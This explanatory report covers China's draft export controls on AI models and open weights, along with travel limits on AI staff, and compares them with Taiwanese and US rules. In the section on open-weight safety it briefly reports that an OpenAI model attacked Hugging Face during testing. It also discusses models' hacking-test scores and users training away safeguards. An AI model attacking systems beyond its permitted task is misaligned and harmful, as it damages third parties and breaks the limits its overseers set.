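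The fear that AI staff could be arrested abroad has some basis. AFP noted that China and the United States had each accused the other in recent months of stealing AI capabilities, and such accusations could lead to criminal charges. But Meng's case concerned alleged bank fraud, and I know of no comparable arrest of a Chinese AI researcher over their employer's models.

That precedent is a better argument for giving people at risk a specific warning than for requiring permission to travel. The traveller bears most of the danger and can weigh it, with good legal advice, before accepting an invitation. The government also has an interest, because another country can use a prisoner as leverage, but that interest depends on the destination, whereas the approval system Bloomberg described covers overseas travel in general.

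### The right to leave one's country

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this a treaty obligation but permits limits that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not fully bound by it. China's 2012 exit law protects citizens' "lawful rights and interests" in leaving and entering the country, which allows other laws to define how far those rights go.

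The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, concluded in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. It must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate in each individual case. By that standard, a temporary travel ban on an engineer who was about to hand over controlled technology might be acceptable. An unpublished rule requiring people in important jobs to get permission for every trip would almost certainly fail, because the people affected cannot read the rule or see when it will end.

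The reported extension of travel restrictions to families is the hardest part to defend. Its most likely purpose is to make sure that the executive comes home, or to prevent a family from emigrating in stages. It may well work, but it restricts people who know no secrets and have no say over where their relative works.

### How Taiwan and the United States handle the same problem

Taiwan also requires some technology workers to get permission before visiting mainland China. The requirement comes from a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with the mainland and applies to people who work on designated core technologies with substantial government funding. Violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million. Taiwan's government publishes the list of technologies, and the rule covers only travel to the mainland, so an engineer subject to it can still attend a conference in Vancouver or take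 a job in California.

The United States mainly controls the transfer of knowledge. Its deemed-export rule, like China's Export Control Law, covers controlled technology shared with foreigners inside the country. Whether a company needs a licence to share it depends on the foreigner's home country. Published information, fundamental research and permanent residents are exempt. The rule can burden people because of their nationality, for example by keeping a Chinese engineer off a project in California, but it does not stop anyone from travelling abroad.

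China's export catalogue has no deemed-export rule. Adding one for listed AI technologies would let MOFCOM punish unlicensed disclosures wherever they happened, without restricting ordinary travel. It would do little to stop an engineer from emigrating and using general skills for a competitor. If China's government wants to prevent that as well, a published rule that names the technologies covered, sets a fixed time limit and allows an independent appeal would restrict far fewer people than the system Bloomberg described.

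## Can China restrict exports of AI models and keep releasing open ones?

Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models, so people anywhere can run them. The draft that China's ministries issued on 16 October 2026 would make models of that class restricted technologies, which need an export licence. To protect open releases, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposes giving them an automatic licence, which it would grant on filing without judging the merits. How well this protects open releases depends largely on whether officials could ever refuse such a licence, which is untested because the draft is not yet in force.

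### From the first proposals to the draft

In June 2026 Chinese researchers proposed a list of 63 technologies to control. A month later the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was consulting AI and chip companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, on how to keep strategically important technology in China. The ideas covered models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Some of the companies warned that controls could slow development.

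On 17 July, while the ministry was still working on the draft, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness". In the same speech, he also called for security and "controllability". Some observers took the first remark as a decision in favour of open weights, but the China analyst Graham Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

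### What the draft would control

The draft would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

One test for AI models is the data used to train them. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Under China's Data Security Law, core data concerns matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Important data is a broader category, covering data that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked.

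The ministries would restrict AI agents above a set performance level and prohibit those built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. They would also prohibit technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. The hardware entries include AI chip design and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the design of AI chips with stacked components among the proposed bans.

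A large model trained on ordinary data would still be restricted if it met any one of three tests, which Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports as follows:

- Its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights.
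- Its capability is in the global top ten.

These tests would restrict different models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters on every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters on each token. One that used 100 billion would need about 167 trillion tokens, more than four times what Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. So the parameter test would restrict that model long before the computing test did.

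The top-ten test could also cover a small, efficient model. It is the hardest of the three to apply because MOFCOM's public explanation doesn't specify which ranking to use or when to check it. A developer might not know before release whether its model meets the test, and a model that ranked ninth in October could rank fifteenth by December.

### Registration now, licences later

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals on 2 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final list by early December. The July 2025 catalogue therefore remains in force, and the new bans and licence requirements do not yet apply.

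Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology named in the draft has had to register it with MOFCOM first, even if the export was already under way. This applies when a company transfers ownership abroad or licenses the technology for use abroad. It also applies when the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign, which would cover a sale like Manus's even if no files moved. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases too.

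Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The announcement includes no step for officials to approve or reject a registration, so for now even a technology on the proposed prohibited list could in principle leave China after registration, unless another law forbids it. In practice, registering the export would alert MOFCOM, which could then impose a temporary restriction under the Foreign Trade Law.

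The form suits ordinary contracts better than open releases. The exporter fills in who will receive the technology, in which country, and at what expected price. A developer that posts weights online cannot list everyone who will download them, and usually charges nothing.

### How one large model could reach foreign users

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Its weights are already public, so the draft would not restrict further downloads. An unreleased successor of similar size would be a restricted technology because of that size, even if its developer used no core or important data. MOFCOM's spokesperson explained how the draft would treat most of the ways such a model could reach foreign users.

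| Route | Treatment under the draft | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| API access, with the weights in China | No technology export licence | Whether a customer could take away a version adapted to its needs |
| First public release of the weights | Automatic licence | Whether officials could refuse, and on what grounds |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | When a modified version becomes a new technology |
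| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | How this differs from "lightweight" installation on a user's device, which is exempt |
| The developer's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence available | Whether rented servers count as the developer's own |
| Sale of the technology abroad | Ordinary licence | How to treat a sale that combines public weights with unpublished training methods |

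The developer could offer API access without a licence, but would need one to install the unreleased model at a foreign bank. The two official decisions for an ordinary licence could take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3, so a wait that long gives some support to the companies' warning about slower development.

Publishing the weights first would avoid most of this delay. Once they were public, the draft would no longer cover them, and the bank could install the model itself. The draft therefore gives companies a reason to release models openly. It would be hardest on companies that want to keep their weights secret while selling copies for foreign customers to run on their own servers. Open releases would lose this advantage if officials could refuse the automatic licence, because officials would then control both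 open releases and private sales.

### What China gains from open weights

Open weights have helped Chinese companies win foreign users despite American limits on their access to advanced chips. A developer with too few chips may struggle to serve customers while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, foreign companies can run the model on their own chips. Webster adds that open models may improve foreigners' view of China, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and push American competitors to lower their prices. Outside programmers also find faults and build improvements that the developer can use.

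In return, the developer gives up control of the model. It can stop offering an API but has no way to recall weights that people have already downloaded. Competitors can study those weights or sell access to the same model.

Figures on foreign use are patchy. In *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, the brokerage analysts 张 and 陈 (2026) cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. By 7 April 2026, Chinese models had been used more than American ones on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row. The analysts attribute the appeal of Chinese models partly to prices close to cost, so openness does not fully explain their popularity.

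OpenRouter's figures don't show shares of the world market, because they leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. The second group would lose the most if open releases stopped. The data predate the draft by six months, so they can't show whether the draft has deterred foreign users.

### Could officials refuse an automatic licence?

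MOFCOM says automatic licences will "basically" let companies export as soon as they file. It presents this as support for open-source AI and says that most AI technology will remain free to export. Officials normally must grant an automatic licence once the paperwork is complete. But the word "basically" allows for exceptions, and MOFCOM has not said what they might be.

Catherine Thorbecke was warier, arguing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. She wrote that foreign start-ups and research institutions had come to depend on those models and might suffer even more than China's AI industry if the models disappeared.

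Even without the draft, China's government could stop companies from releasing weights. Webster wrote in August that it could "certainly" do so, by law or by other means, and inferred that officials had not seen models such as Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But the draft would make this easier, because developers would have to file before each release. The ministries could also remove the automatic licence in a later revision of the catalogue, which could take effect immediately, as the August 2020 revision did.

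A foreign company can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it cannot be sure of getting later versions, including ones that fix security faults. That risk matters mainly when the company is choosing its next model.

### What developers have done since October

The first evidence came within a week, on 22 October, when Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese AI developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones. If MiniMax could register models before releasing them, the process may have been fairly light.

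Some headlines overstated this. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called it state approval, but the announcement requires only registration. The news came from an account affiliated with state media, in a post meant to calm fears of a ban. According to Stan, neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Two well-known companies registered quickly, which shows that the system can work, but not how officials would treat a model that worried them.

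Other developers kept publishing too. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 within days of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. A month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). These releases are good evidence that Beijing had not already decided to close China's best models. They don't show how the automatic licence would work, because no developer needs one yet.

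Alibaba, by contrast, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. That decision may have had nothing to do with the draft, since Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed. A large cloud company can earn more by selling access to its best model than by letting competitors host it, and it needs attention less than a start-up does.

The draft may encourage some smaller companies to expand abroad. The founder of an AI start-up told Cailian Press that unclear rules had led companies to hold back foreign business, and the two registrations gave others an example to follow. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had accepted many of the companies' suggestions and companies now wanted more detailed instructions.

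### Would the controls prevent misuse?

Keeping dangerous tools from criminals is a different aim from protecting Chinese companies' lead. MOFCOM warns that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and that such tools could also endanger other countries if armed groups or criminals got them. This is a strong reason to ban exports of software built to write and disguise malicious code.

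Such software is harder to distinguish from a capable general model, which can also write malicious code. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. In August Webster had cited a US and British government analysis that rated the hacking abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind the frontier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's later score makes that finding less reassuring.

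Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead Beijing to restrict open weights. He considered a political threat from dissidents with open models much less likely, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the state watches China's internet closely.

The draft's strictest checks are in the wrong place for preventing misuse. An API provider can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. A foreign bank that installs a model is a known customer with a contract. After an open release, anyone can run the model without supervision and try to train away its safeguards. Yet the bank's installation would need an ordinary licence, while the open release would need only an automatic one. This arrangement makes more sense if the goal is to win users abroad while keeping unpublished technology from competitors.

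Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them makes AI safer because researchers outside the company can examine the model. Yuyuan Tantian says testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more institutions can look for dangers. Open models can also help people defend against cyberattacks. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) links to a July report that an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing, and that people used an open Zhipu model to repair vulnerabilities.

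But outside testing after a release may find a danger too late to stop it. China could require developers to submit the results of hacking tests when they apply for the automatic licence, and refuse only models that crossed a published limit. The licence would then be less automatic, but developers would know in advance what could stop a release. A limit based on test results would address misuse more directly than one based on the number of parameters.

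### The American comparison

The United States has also used export controls on AI models. According to Lawfare, its Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they returned on 1 July. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government described the order as a ban on foreign parties using the models. China's draft is milder in this respect, because foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API.

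An earlier American plan was more lenient on open releases. The AI diffusion framework of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted all published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. China's draft exempts weights that are already public, but a developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model.

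Yuyuan Tantian also contrasts the American framework, which treated countries differently, with Chinese rules based on objective technical limits. The contrast is weaker than the post suggests, because MOFCOM promises extra help with some technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The June order shows why having the weights matters to foreign users. Anthropic's models are closed, so customers who lost access could not run their own copies during the 19 days before the models returned. A company that had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it even if Beijing banned all further releases.
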